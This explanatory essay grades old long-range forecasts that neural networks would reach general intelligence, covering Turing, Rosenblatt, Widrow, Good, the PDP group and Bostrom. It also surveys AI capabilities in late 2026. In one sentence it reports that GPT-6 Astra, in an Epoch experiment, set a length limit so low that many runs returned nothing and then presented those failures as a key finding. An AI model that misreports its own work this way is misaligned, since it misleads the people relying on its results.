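# Scoring Old Long-Range AI Forecasts Fairly: The Case of Neural Networks

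## Background: neural networks from 1958 to 2026, and why old forecasts are scored

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. It is loosely modeled on the brain, where nerve cells pass signals to one another through connections of varying strength. Since the 1950s, some researchers have predicted that such networks would grow into general intelligence, and others that they would not. Neural networks now underlie all the leading AI systems, so these predictions can now be compared with what happened.

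### How a network learns

Each unit in a network does very little. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came through (the connection's weight), adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b, the bias, is a constant that makes the unit more or less ready to respond, and f is a fixed function. In the earliest networks f was a simple threshold: the unit gave 1 if the total was above zero and 0 otherwise.

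A neural network's weights usually start out random, and a fixed procedure changes them as the network works through examples with known answers. For a single threshold unit, each weight changes by η(t − y)xᵢ, where η is a small step size, t is the correct answer, y is the unit's answer and xᵢ is the input for that weight. The bias follows the same rule with a constant input of 1. The weights and bias stay the same when the unit's answer is correct. Suppose a unit has weights 0.2 and −0.4, a bias of 0 and two inputs that both equal 1. The total is −0.2, so the unit gives 0. If the correct answer is 1 and the step size is 0.5, the weights rise to 0.7 and 0.1, and the bias rises to 0.5. The same inputs now give a total of 1.3, so the unit gives 1, the correct answer.

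This rule breaks down once a network has several layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. The examples give the correct final answer, but they do not give a correct answer for a unit in the middle. Backpropagation solves the problem with calculus. It starts from a single measure of the network's error, L, and works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how much L would change if each weight rose slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

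w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The backward pass takes only a few times as much calculation as running the network forwards, so the method remains practical for networks with billions of weights.

Connectionism is the attempt to build intelligence from networks of this kind. Its rival, symbolic AI, uses explicit symbols and rules written by people. A symbolic translation program contains a dictionary and a grammar that linguists have entered, while a connectionist one starts with random weights and learns from many translated sentences. The symbolic program needs little data, and a person can read its rules, see why it made a mistake and correct the rule responsible. But somebody has to write the knowledge down, and people are bad at stating the rules they use to recognise a face or follow a conversation.

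The two programmes also lead to different kinds of forecast. Progress in symbolic AI depends on how fast people can put knowledge into rules. A neural network can improve with more examples and more compute, which is the amount of calculation available to a system, counted in operations or operations per second. Scaling means improving a learning system by giving it more compute, data and connections while keeping the method much the same. The price of computer hardware has fallen fairly steadily for decades, so a connectionist who believed in scaling could try to forecast a date by extending the trend, though that method may not be sound.

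### From the perceptron to GPT-3

- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published his account of the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights, from whose successors he expected a great deal.
- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book about what such networks cannot compute. Symbolic AI took most of the money and talent in the years that followed, and only a few groups went on working on networks.
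- 1986: David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in the journal *Nature* that backpropagation could train networks with middle layers, and that those layers came to represent useful features of the data. Others had worked out the method before them, but this paper brought many researchers back to connectionism.
- 1990s and 2000s: Networks read handwritten numbers on bank cheques, yet on many problems other statistical methods did as well with less data and less calculation. Ambition was scarce throughout AI. Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of general AI, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that in those years people took anyone who talked of building thinking machines for "a nutcase".
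- 2012: Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million weights in ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Allowed five guesses per picture, it was wrong 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next-best entry. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games.
- 2020: In January Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models, which are networks that predict the next word of a text. Prediction error fell smoothly as compute grew, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, so that ten times the compute cut the error by about 11%. In May OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training.

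Researchers in 1986 would have recognised most of the methods used in the 2012 network. It used some newer techniques, but the larger changes were in the hardware and the supply of labelled images. This long gap makes forecasts hard to grade. Someone scoring a 1958 connectionist prediction in 2005 could cite almost half a century of disappointing results, but would have had reason to reconsider that score in 2012.

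After 2020, companies kept scaling neural networks. They also added a lot of training by trial and error, especially on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found working with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Alpöge credits himself with steering the work towards the right combination of ideas and Claude with most of what came after. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge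 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* includes his announcement and a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, that one week earlier forecasters were still forecasting a proof in 2035.

Results on paid office work are more mixed. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, including logos, sound effects, reports and architectural models, that people had already completed for clients. Human judges compare an AI system's version with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for the next-best model in the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

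The score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the best system still fell short on most of the projects. Even a perfect score would have limited meaning. The projects took people 29 hours on average, but Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, notes that the index leaves out manual work, conversations with the client and jobs that run for months. When scores were far lower, Brand and Burnham (2026) had argued in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that success on the tasks would not imply the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are so self-contained.

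The research institute Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results by the institute's standards for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and none of the tasks would have passed without revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. The evaluation no longer included basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them met the employee standard either.

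Housework lags further behind. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure published results from 30 homes that its humanoid robots had not encountered in training. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots finished the task, such as folding towels, making beds or tidying living rooms, in 56% of trials, against 9% for a version trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends humanoids to clean people's homes, but human operators steer them remotely through the robots' cameras. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* (2026) counts eight robots and nearly a hundred completed cleanings. The robots' bodies are no longer the main expense. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the equivalent of a machine that cost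 about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000, but that more than 60% of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

### Why "has general intelligence arrived?" has no agreed answer

Well-informed people disagree about whether these results amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human thinking. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no generally accepted test exists. The model that prompted both remarks, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments when it could keep its working notes between moves, and 62.7% in the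 standard set-up. The benchmark's makers had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He wants to see systems that keep learning from experience, remember better and make fewer elementary mistakes.

The disagreement is mostly about which abilities the word "AGI" requires, and only a little about what the machines can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that generality and skill are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, whereas the first large language models were general despite being clumsy, so on his view AGI had arrived by 2023. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies in the same article by Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole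 internet to learn. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His answer for Fable 5.2, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is "almost", and he points out that his definition leaves out physical work and most actual jobs. A survey of forecasters that Epoch AI analysed used a much stricter definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Figure's robots alone show that nobody has met that definition.

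A definition can be too strict and too lax at once. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert opinion by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, makes this criticism of the AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The question requires general robotic skill, which a system could lack while doing most remote jobs, but it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights.

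The term "human-level AI", meaning a machine that can do the cognitive work people do, has the same problem, because each forecaster set a different threshold for it. A prediction of "human-level AI by 2026" with no stated threshold would pass by Agüera y Arcas's standard, come close by Mollick's and fail by the survey's. A grade is therefore meaningful only alongside the threshold the forecaster had in mind.

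### What a track record is for

Rosenblatt died in 1971, but people still use the reasoning behind the old forecasts. They project the growth of compute, compare computers with brains, and argue that some abilities are beyond any neural network. Governments, companies and individuals have to rely on such arguments to plan for the coming decades, and past performance is one of the few ways to check which people and methods to trust.

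80,000 Hours uses track records to weigh five groups of AGI forecasters. It credits the heads of AI companies with being among the most accurate about recent progress, but discounts their forecasts for optimism and for their interest in selling the product. AI researchers in general underestimated progress. In 2022 their median forecast was that AI would write simple Python code around 2027, but it was doing so by 2024 at the latest. The review finds none of the groups especially reliable.

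Recent forecasts are easier to score than old ones, but they provide little evidence about long-range forecasting. Epoch AI examined one-year forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Accuracy on one kind of question evidently did not guarantee accuracy on another. Participants who expected machines to surpass workers at every task by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later, so a year of results could not show which group had the better long-range view. Forecasts from the 1950s to the 2000s are fewer and vaguer, but they are the only direct evidence of how well anyone predicts AI decades ahead.

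The evidence is also easy to misuse through selective quotation. Enthusiasts can quote only the successes, such as Rosenblatt's expectation that machines would recognise faces, and present connectionists as prophets whom the establishment ignored, while sceptics can quote only the failures and dismiss seventy years of AI forecasting. Either group could use the 2025 survey, whose participants look remarkably accurate on the FrontierMath question and badly wrong on the revenue question. Both results could be quoted accurately, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge how far to trust the same people next time.

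## What early advocates of neural networks predicted, and how much of it happened

Early advocates of neural networks often get credit for predicting that networks would work. That prediction combines five claims, and an advocate could believe some of them and doubt the rest.

- Learning: networks can learn to do useful tasks from examples.
- Size: they do better with more units, more data and more compute.
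- Method: the improvement needs no fundamentally new method, so anyone who has a working network need only enlarge it.
- Generality: the improvement continues until networks have general intelligence.
- Date: they get there by a stated year.

The learning claim had come true by the 1990s, when networks read handwritten cheques. The size claim had strong support by 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues found that language models improve smoothly with compute. The generality claim is still in dispute.

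Whether the method claim was right depends on which network the forecaster wanted to enlarge. Nobody could have scaled the 1958 perceptron into GPT-3, because the perceptron's learning rule could not train middle layers. A forecaster who said in 1986 that backpropagation needed only bigger computers would have been much closer to the truth. Researchers have added much since then, including the transformer, a 2017 network design that processes each word of a text using information taken directly from other words. Whether the transformer is fundamentally new is a matter of judgement, but researchers still train it by backpropagation, so there is good reason to treat it as an improvement to the old method.

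### Turing's unorganised machines

Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out what computers can do in principle, described trainable networks ten years before Rosenblatt. Turing (1948), in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, called them "unorganised machines". In the simplest kind, every unit takes two inputs, x and y, each of them 0 or 1, and passes on

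1 − xy

so the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any logical operation out of this one, and a network with enough units could therefore do any calculation that fits in its memory. But Turing's units had random wiring, and a random network does nothing useful. He added a switch to each connection, which either reversed the signal or blocked it, and proposed that a teacher set the switches through "appropriate interference, mimicking education".

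His main argument was a comparison with children. He thought a baby's cortex was largely unorganised and that upbringing and schooling organised it. He argued that a network with enough units could learn in a similar way to do anything a digital computer can do.

This was a claim about what training could achieve, and Turing did not forecast that anyone would achieve it. He had no efficient procedure for setting the switches. He suggested simulating the network and its education on a computer, as nearly all neural network researchers have done since. He deserves credit for the learning claim and a little for the size claim, because he said that success required enough units but not that performance would rise steadily as networks grew. The comparison with a baby implies that networks could reach general intelligence, but the 1948 report gives no date for it.

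The date people associate with Turing comes from his 1950 paper on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, summarise his estimate as a 30% pass rate by 2000. He was writing about digital computers in general, so that estimate doesn't belong in a score for his networks. The 1948 report was not published until 1968, and the first perceptron papers did not refer to it.

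### What Rosenblatt himself forecast

Rosenblatt wrote enough for a grader to check what he expected. Rosenblatt (1958) presented his theory to psychologists in *The Perceptron*. In a perceptron, a grid of light-sensitive points sends signals through random, fixed connections to a large set of threshold units, which he called association units. These drive response units, which give the machine's answer, such as "square" or "circle". Only the strength of the association units' signals changes with experience.

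Rosenblatt worked out when such a machine would recognise pictures it had never seen. Let Pₐ be the chance that an association unit responds to a given picture, and let P_c be the chance that a unit which responds to one picture also responds to another. The machine does better than guessing if

P_c (different classes) < Pₐ < P_c (same class)

A unit that fires for one square must be more likely than the average unit to fire for another square, and less likely to fire for a circle. Training on some squares then strengthens many of the units that fire for new squares.

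The same summer, Rosenblatt (1958) quantified this in *Research Trends*, his laboratory's magazine. He predicted that a machine with 100 association units for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time on a figure it had seen before and 85% of the time on a new one. With unlimited training, both rates would settle at 88.7%. Further gains would require more units, and accuracy would approach 100% as their number grew. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer agreed with all the main predictions.

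Rosenblatt used mathematics and an experiment to argue that adding units would reduce the perceptron's error on a kind of task it could already learn. He did not argue that more units would give it new kinds of ability.

Near the end of his theoretical paper, Rosenblatt wrote that he did not think the perceptron could manage speech, communication and thinking "without further modification in principle". It could learn to name a picture's colour if the picture was on the left and its shape if it was on the right. But it generally could not name the object to the left of the square, because the answer depended on a relation between two things. He compared its behaviour with that of certain brain-damaged patients and concluded that handling relations required "some system, more advanced in principle than the perceptron". The journal received the paper in April 1958, so he had reached this view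 before the newspapers wrote about him.

Rosenblatt was much bolder in the magazine article, where he told readers they were about to witness the birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings without human training. He had found that if the strength of each association unit decayed over time, the perceptron would begin to sort pictures into classes by itself. He described this cautiously in the journal, for pictures from two dissimilar classes, but told magazine readers that it should work in any environment and that the resulting concepts would tend to be meaningful.

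He also listed applications there, and his wording became less confident as the list went on. In principle, the perceptron could read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He placed a machine that heard one language and produced another one stage beyond what then seemed attainable. The perceptron might also search libraries and write abstracts of scientific papers. In the more distant future, it might help fly aircraft, or travel on a spacecraft and describe what it found.

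Much of this list has come true. Networks read handwriting, transcribe speech, translate it and summarise papers. Rosenblatt thought that coupling a perceptron to a conventional computer might overcome difficulties with grammar and syntax. Language models instead learn both from text, without a separate grammar program. Aircraft were landing automatically in the 1960s, but they used ordinary control systems rather than neural networks. Planetary rovers still send most of their pictures to Earth for people to describe.

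Rosenblatt gave no dates for the applications. He wrote that "the next stage" might take "two years or ten years", but this followed a list of laboratory work that included making cheaper units and testing the machine on speech and faces. He also warned that practical applications would not come in the immediate future. His one firm date was for a working model of the self-organising perceptron, due within a year. The laboratory demonstrated its Mark I machine publicly in June 1960, so he missed even that date.

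In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) proved that a perceptron with enough association units can represent any way of sorting a set of pictures into two classes, and that his training procedure will find a solution whenever one exists. He also explained that if there are more pictures than association units, the network cannot represent some ways of sorting them. Each picture adds a separate constraint on the weights, and the network can adjust only as many weights independently as it has association units.

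Rosenblatt was frank about the failures. The basic perceptron generalised poorly and had essentially no ability to recognise a test picture that shared no grid points with the training pictures. He thought complex scenes and abstract relations probably needed principles that nobody had found yet. He also listed an efficient way to train the connections in front of the association units among the leading open problems. Backpropagation solved that problem and became widely known in 1986, about a quarter of a century later. His book has a section on "back-propagating" error correction, but that early procedure did not use the calculus of the later method.

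The Mark I stored its weights in motor-driven dials and used a large plug board for its wiring. He called both intolerable for very large systems, and he also correctly expected solid-state electronics to solve the problem.

Other judgements in the book have held up poorly. He thought that pattern recognition in speech was already solved in theory, except for problems such as splitting speech into its component sounds. Reliable speech recognition took another half-century. He also thought that a computer would probably need to share people's sensory experience to understand what words refer to, and that it would need this understanding before it could be useful for solving problems. But GPT-3 learned from text alone, and later language models solved hard problems in mathematics and programming with little reliance on images or sound.

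Rosenblatt therefore earns credit for the learning claim and for a limited version of the size claim. He was right to reject the method claim for his own perceptron. He did not forecast that perceptrons would reach general intelligence, though he said their "descendants" might be capable of perception in a broad sense.

### What reporters and sponsors added

A reader who knows Rosenblatt only from the *New York Times* would grade him on quite different claims. On 8 July 1958, the newspaper reported that the US Navy, which paid for the research, had shown the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The same report said that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly, but it did not name who predicted this. The *Times* ran a second story on 13 July, with the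 headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

Some of the extravagant claims came from Rosenblatt himself. The *Times* reported him as saying that it would be possible in principle to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* also attributes this remark to him. It was an extraordinary claim to make about a machine that had only just learned to tell left from right. But he was describing what someone could build, and he gave no date and did not promise that anyone would build it. There is also still no accepted test for consciousness.

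In the preface to his 1962 book, Rosenblatt complained that the press had gone about its job like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and he quoted an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He also wrote that the perceptron was a model of the brain and that artificial intelligence was not his main concern. The complaint is partly fair, and a grader should not count the Navy's prediction of a walking computer as his. But his own magazine article began with machines that have human qualities.

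Specialists can distort a forecast as badly as reporters do. In a column for the magazine *AI*, the roboticist Brooks (1988) recalled that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that computer programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would talk to neural networks in English. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he looked up the source, a paper by Bernard Widrow, who built networks from adjustable units called ADALINEs. Widrow had connected six of them, with a total of 102 weights, to an ordinary computer. Bad soldering and similar faults kept about a quarter of the weights from adapting, but the machine had learned to compensate. Widrow planned to have 1,500 weights within the next year.

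Widrow wrote that people would teach the computers of the future in the language of men instead of programming them. He gave no date for this and planned only a larger machine for the following year, but Brooks had combined the two into one forecast. Brooks admitted overstating the forecast, but he still thought that Widrow had gone well beyond his evidence. Brooks estimated that the vision needed more than a billion times as many weights as the machine Widrow was planning. People do now ask networks in plain English to write programs, so Widrow was right about where computing was heading, though he said almost nothing about how far off it was.

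### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good made the forecast that comes closest to the popular idea of what early connectionists believed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He thought that such a machine was "most likely to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". The paper grew out of talks he had given from October 1962.

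In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces, he also called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He expected it to be the last invention that people need make, because it would design better machines, which would design better ones still. He called this process an "intelligence explosion".

The two judgements are separate, and it matters which one a grader scores. If "more probable than not" means a probability above 0.5, and "most likely" also means a probability above 0.5, then the probability he implied for an ultraintelligent neural machine by the end of 2000 was only above

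0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This assumes that his view about the design applied equally to a machine built before 2001. "Most likely" could also mean only that neural circuitry was more likely than any other single design, which would lower the figure further. Good therefore never quite said that neural networks would probably produce ultraintelligence by 2000, although it is easy to read his two remarks together that way.

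Good's reasons came mostly from theories of the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that nerve cells which are often active together strengthen their connections and form groups, called cell assemblies, that represent ideas. Good modified this into a theory of smaller "subassemblies", which he thought would partly explain how the first ultraintelligent machine behaved. Since enormous numbers of brain cells work at the same time, he wanted a machine that was just as parallel. He suggested giving the artificial neurons tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Neurons tuned to nearby frequencies would be connected, and the closer the tuning, the stronger the connection.

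Good did not think size was enough. He wrote that to design the machine "we need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both". His optimism about AI also rested on more than networks. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about eight years because of better computers and, especially, better programming techniques. His examples were symbolic programs, such as one that had found an elegant proof in geometry.

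He got the date wrong, since no machine in 2000 came close to his threshold. None has met it as of December 2026, when the best AI system's work on freelance projects is still worse than the professional's more often than not. But he gave the forecast a probability just above one half, so he deserves a milder penalty than if he had been certain.

The forecast about design looks much better. Every leading AI system is a vast neural network running on chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Its units are numbers in a computer's memory, not physical neurons with radios, but "artificial neural circuitry" seems a fair description of what the computer simulates. Good made this forecast when symbolic programs had the more impressive results. However, engineers don't use Hebb's rule or the theory of subassemblies to train today's leading models.

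### The Parallel Distributed Processing group

Few people had worked on neural networks for two decades when a group led by David Rumelhart and James McClelland made the case for them again in the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). The group, mostly psychologists and computer scientists, wanted to explain how people think. They argued that knowledge lies in the strengths of many connections, and that behaviour that seems to follow rules can arise without them.

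Their best-known example was a network that learned the past tense of English verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and it got the irregular ones right. When they trained it on 410 more, most of them regular, it began to add the regular ending to irregular verbs, as young children do when they say "goed". Later it mostly recovered. They then tested it on 86 verbs it had not been trained on, and it produced a reasonable past tense for most of them. The network had learned something useful from examples, though critics soon pointed out strange errors and questioned the order in which Rumelhart and McClelland had presented the verbs.

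The volumes also contain a long account of backpropagation, which concludes that Minsky and Papert had been too pessimistic about networks with several layers. That conclusion was right, although the demonstrations were tiny, and many of the networks had fewer than a hundred units.

Rumelhart and McClelland came closest to a claim about size in an aside about animals. They asked why people are smarter than rats if all brains work by the same principles. They answered that people have much more cortex, and also grow up among other people and with the tools that a culture has developed for organising thought. On this view, much of human intelligence comes from having more of the same material and better things to learn from. That is close to a later argument for scaling up data as well as compute. But Rumelhart and McClelland were explaining a difference between species, and they did not recommend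 building a network the size of a human cortex.

One chapter suggested that a neural network, which is good at quick recognition, could do step-by-step reasoning by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, as people do in long multiplication on paper. Language models now solve hard problems in much this way, producing pages of working before they answer.

The group made no forecast about when, or whether, machines would reach general intelligence. Its members stated the learning claim, gave good evidence for it, and supplied the method that other people later scaled. That was a great scientific contribution, but it shouldn't be scored as a forecast of general intelligence. The revival they led was visible outside the field within two years. *Artificial Intelligence*, the winter 1988 issue of the American Academy's journal *Daedalus*, included one essay on "neural nets" and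 another on "the new connectionism".

### Bostrom's case for superintelligence by 2033

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more quantitative case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills.

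He began with the brain's computing power. Multiplying his estimates of the number of nerve cells, the connections per cell, the signals per second on each connection and the bits per signal gives

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as an upper limit, because the brain seems to do much of its work several times over. For a lower figure he took an estimate of 10¹⁴ from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer programs that do a similar job. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹². If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of the same power.

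This part of the forecast was nearly right, and few long-range forecasts about AI have been as specific and as accurate. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, and the leading AI laboratories had comparable machines within a few years.

Bostrom relied on networks that learn for the software. He doubted that a hand-built collection of facts and rules would ever convince sceptics. He based his case for learning on evidence that the cortex is a fairly general-purpose mechanism. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who lost their sight early in life use the visual cortex to read Braille. If one kind of tissue can learn such different jobs, he reasoned,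 engineers may not have to design a separate mechanism for each ability. He was largely right, since much the same network design can now handle text, pictures and sound.

He was wrong about which learning method would do it. He wrote that backpropagation works for networks of up to a few thousand neurons "but it doesn't scale well". He thought Hebb's rule might scale better, but that it would need help from learning by reward and perhaps from rules scientists had yet to discover. He predicted that neuroscience would supply the missing principles in about fifteen years, which he called "a wild guess".

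Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, fifteen years after 1997. Bostrom should not get credit for this coincidence, because the network learned by backpropagation and no discovery about the brain's learning rules had made it possible.

Bostrom's other objection to backpropagation was more reasonable. The method needs a correct answer for every output, and he could not see where so many answers would come from outside a few specialised tasks. Language models avoid this problem because they predict the next word in a text, and the text already contains the correct answer. He had expected cameras, microphones and robot limbs to provide the large amount of experience needed.

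In a postscript from March 2008, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. The abstract reads like a forecast for that year, but he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately. Although 2033 has not arrived, his hardware forecast already deserves credit and his rejection of backpropagation counts somewhat against him, whatever happens by then.

### Did believing in networks mean believing in scaling?

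None of these advocates predicted that scaling would suffice. To do so, they would have had to claim that an existing learning method, kept roughly fixed, would produce general intelligence given enough compute and data. That prediction combines three of the five claims, those about size, method and generality.

The clearest example is Rosenblatt, who believed that networks learn and that larger ones make fewer errors, but still thought the perceptron needed something new in principle before it could handle relations. I. J. Good expected ultraintelligence to come from neural circuitry but wanted a better theory of the brain first. Bostrom put more weight on compute than any of the others, but he rejected the method that later scaled.

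Even if the early connectionists all took the brain as their model, it does not follow that they believed any large enough network would be intelligent. The brain is a large network and is intelligent, but this supports only the conclusion that a large enough network of the right kind would be intelligent. It does not show how to find the right kind, and Rosenblatt, Good and Bostrom all thought that researchers had not found it yet.

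Some of the confusion arises because "improve" can mean getting better at one task or becoming able to do new ones. Rosenblatt showed that the error on squares and circles shrinks as a perceptron grows. GPT-3 was surprising because it could do several things that nobody had specifically trained it to do. An advocate could be right about the first kind of improvement without knowing that the second was possible.

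So the early advocates' record is good evidence that some researchers picked the right kind of system decades before it succeeded, but it gives only limited support to the current argument that more compute will be enough. Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg provide a better test of forecasts that rely more on compute, because each tied a date for human-level AI to the growth of computing power.

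The table marks each claim as stated, implied or absent in the forecaster's own writing.

| Forecaster | Learning | Size | Method | Generality | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1948 | Stated | Implied: enough units are a condition | Absent | Implied | Absent |
| Rosenblatt, 1958–62 | Stated | Stated, for recognition tasks | Absent: he denied it | Absent for the perceptron, implied for its successors | Absent |
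| Widrow, 1962 | Stated | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent: others supplied 1963 |
| Good, 1965 | Implied | Implied: "vast" circuitry | Absent: he wanted a better theory of the brain | Stated | Stated: by the end of 2000, "more probable than not" |
| Parallel Distributed Processing group, 1986 | Stated | Implied, in a comparison of people with rats | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Stated | Stated for hardware, denied for backpropagation | Absent: he expected new learning rules | Stated | Stated: a case for 2033, later put at under 50% |

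## Turning an old text into a claim that can be graded

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000. Anyone can mark that forecast wrong, because he said what the machine would be able to do and when it would arrive. Most old remarks about AI give a grader less to work with. A gradable forecast has five parts:

- an event that either happens or does not
- a date by which it should happen
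- a place or scope, such as one laboratory or most American homes
- a way to check whether it happened
- a degree of confidence, preferably a probability.

Good supplied nearly all of these. Success at any laboratory in the world would count, and "more probable than not" is a rough statement of confidence. He named no test, but the forecast missed by too much for that to matter. Rosenblatt described a machine that would hear one language and produce another, but he gave no date, so nobody could ever have marked him wrong.

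When a part is missing, the grader has to supply it, and the grade can depend heavily on what the grader chooses. Ray Kurzweil says that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were right. An independent grader who checked a list of his predictions put the figure at 7%.

### How old forecasts fall short

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He looked for big collections of forecasts that somebody had already graded, and he commissioned a new study of old forecasts. His main finding was that it is hard to learn much from these forecasts.

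Some forecasts in the commissioned study were precise enough to grade. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so a grader can say that the forecast was wrong and by how much. A 1980 forecast was for the world's population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It actually grew to about 6.1 billion.

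It is much harder to grade a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or only at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but if the machine must reason well about whatever it encounters, the forecast failed. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet has grown steadily since the late 1960s, so the grade depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

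Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. In 1967, somebody predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers found two sources for the actual number, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely gave numerical probabilities. Someone who gets half their forecasts right was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Old texts mostly use words like "possibly" and "likely", and readers differ widely on what probability each word means.

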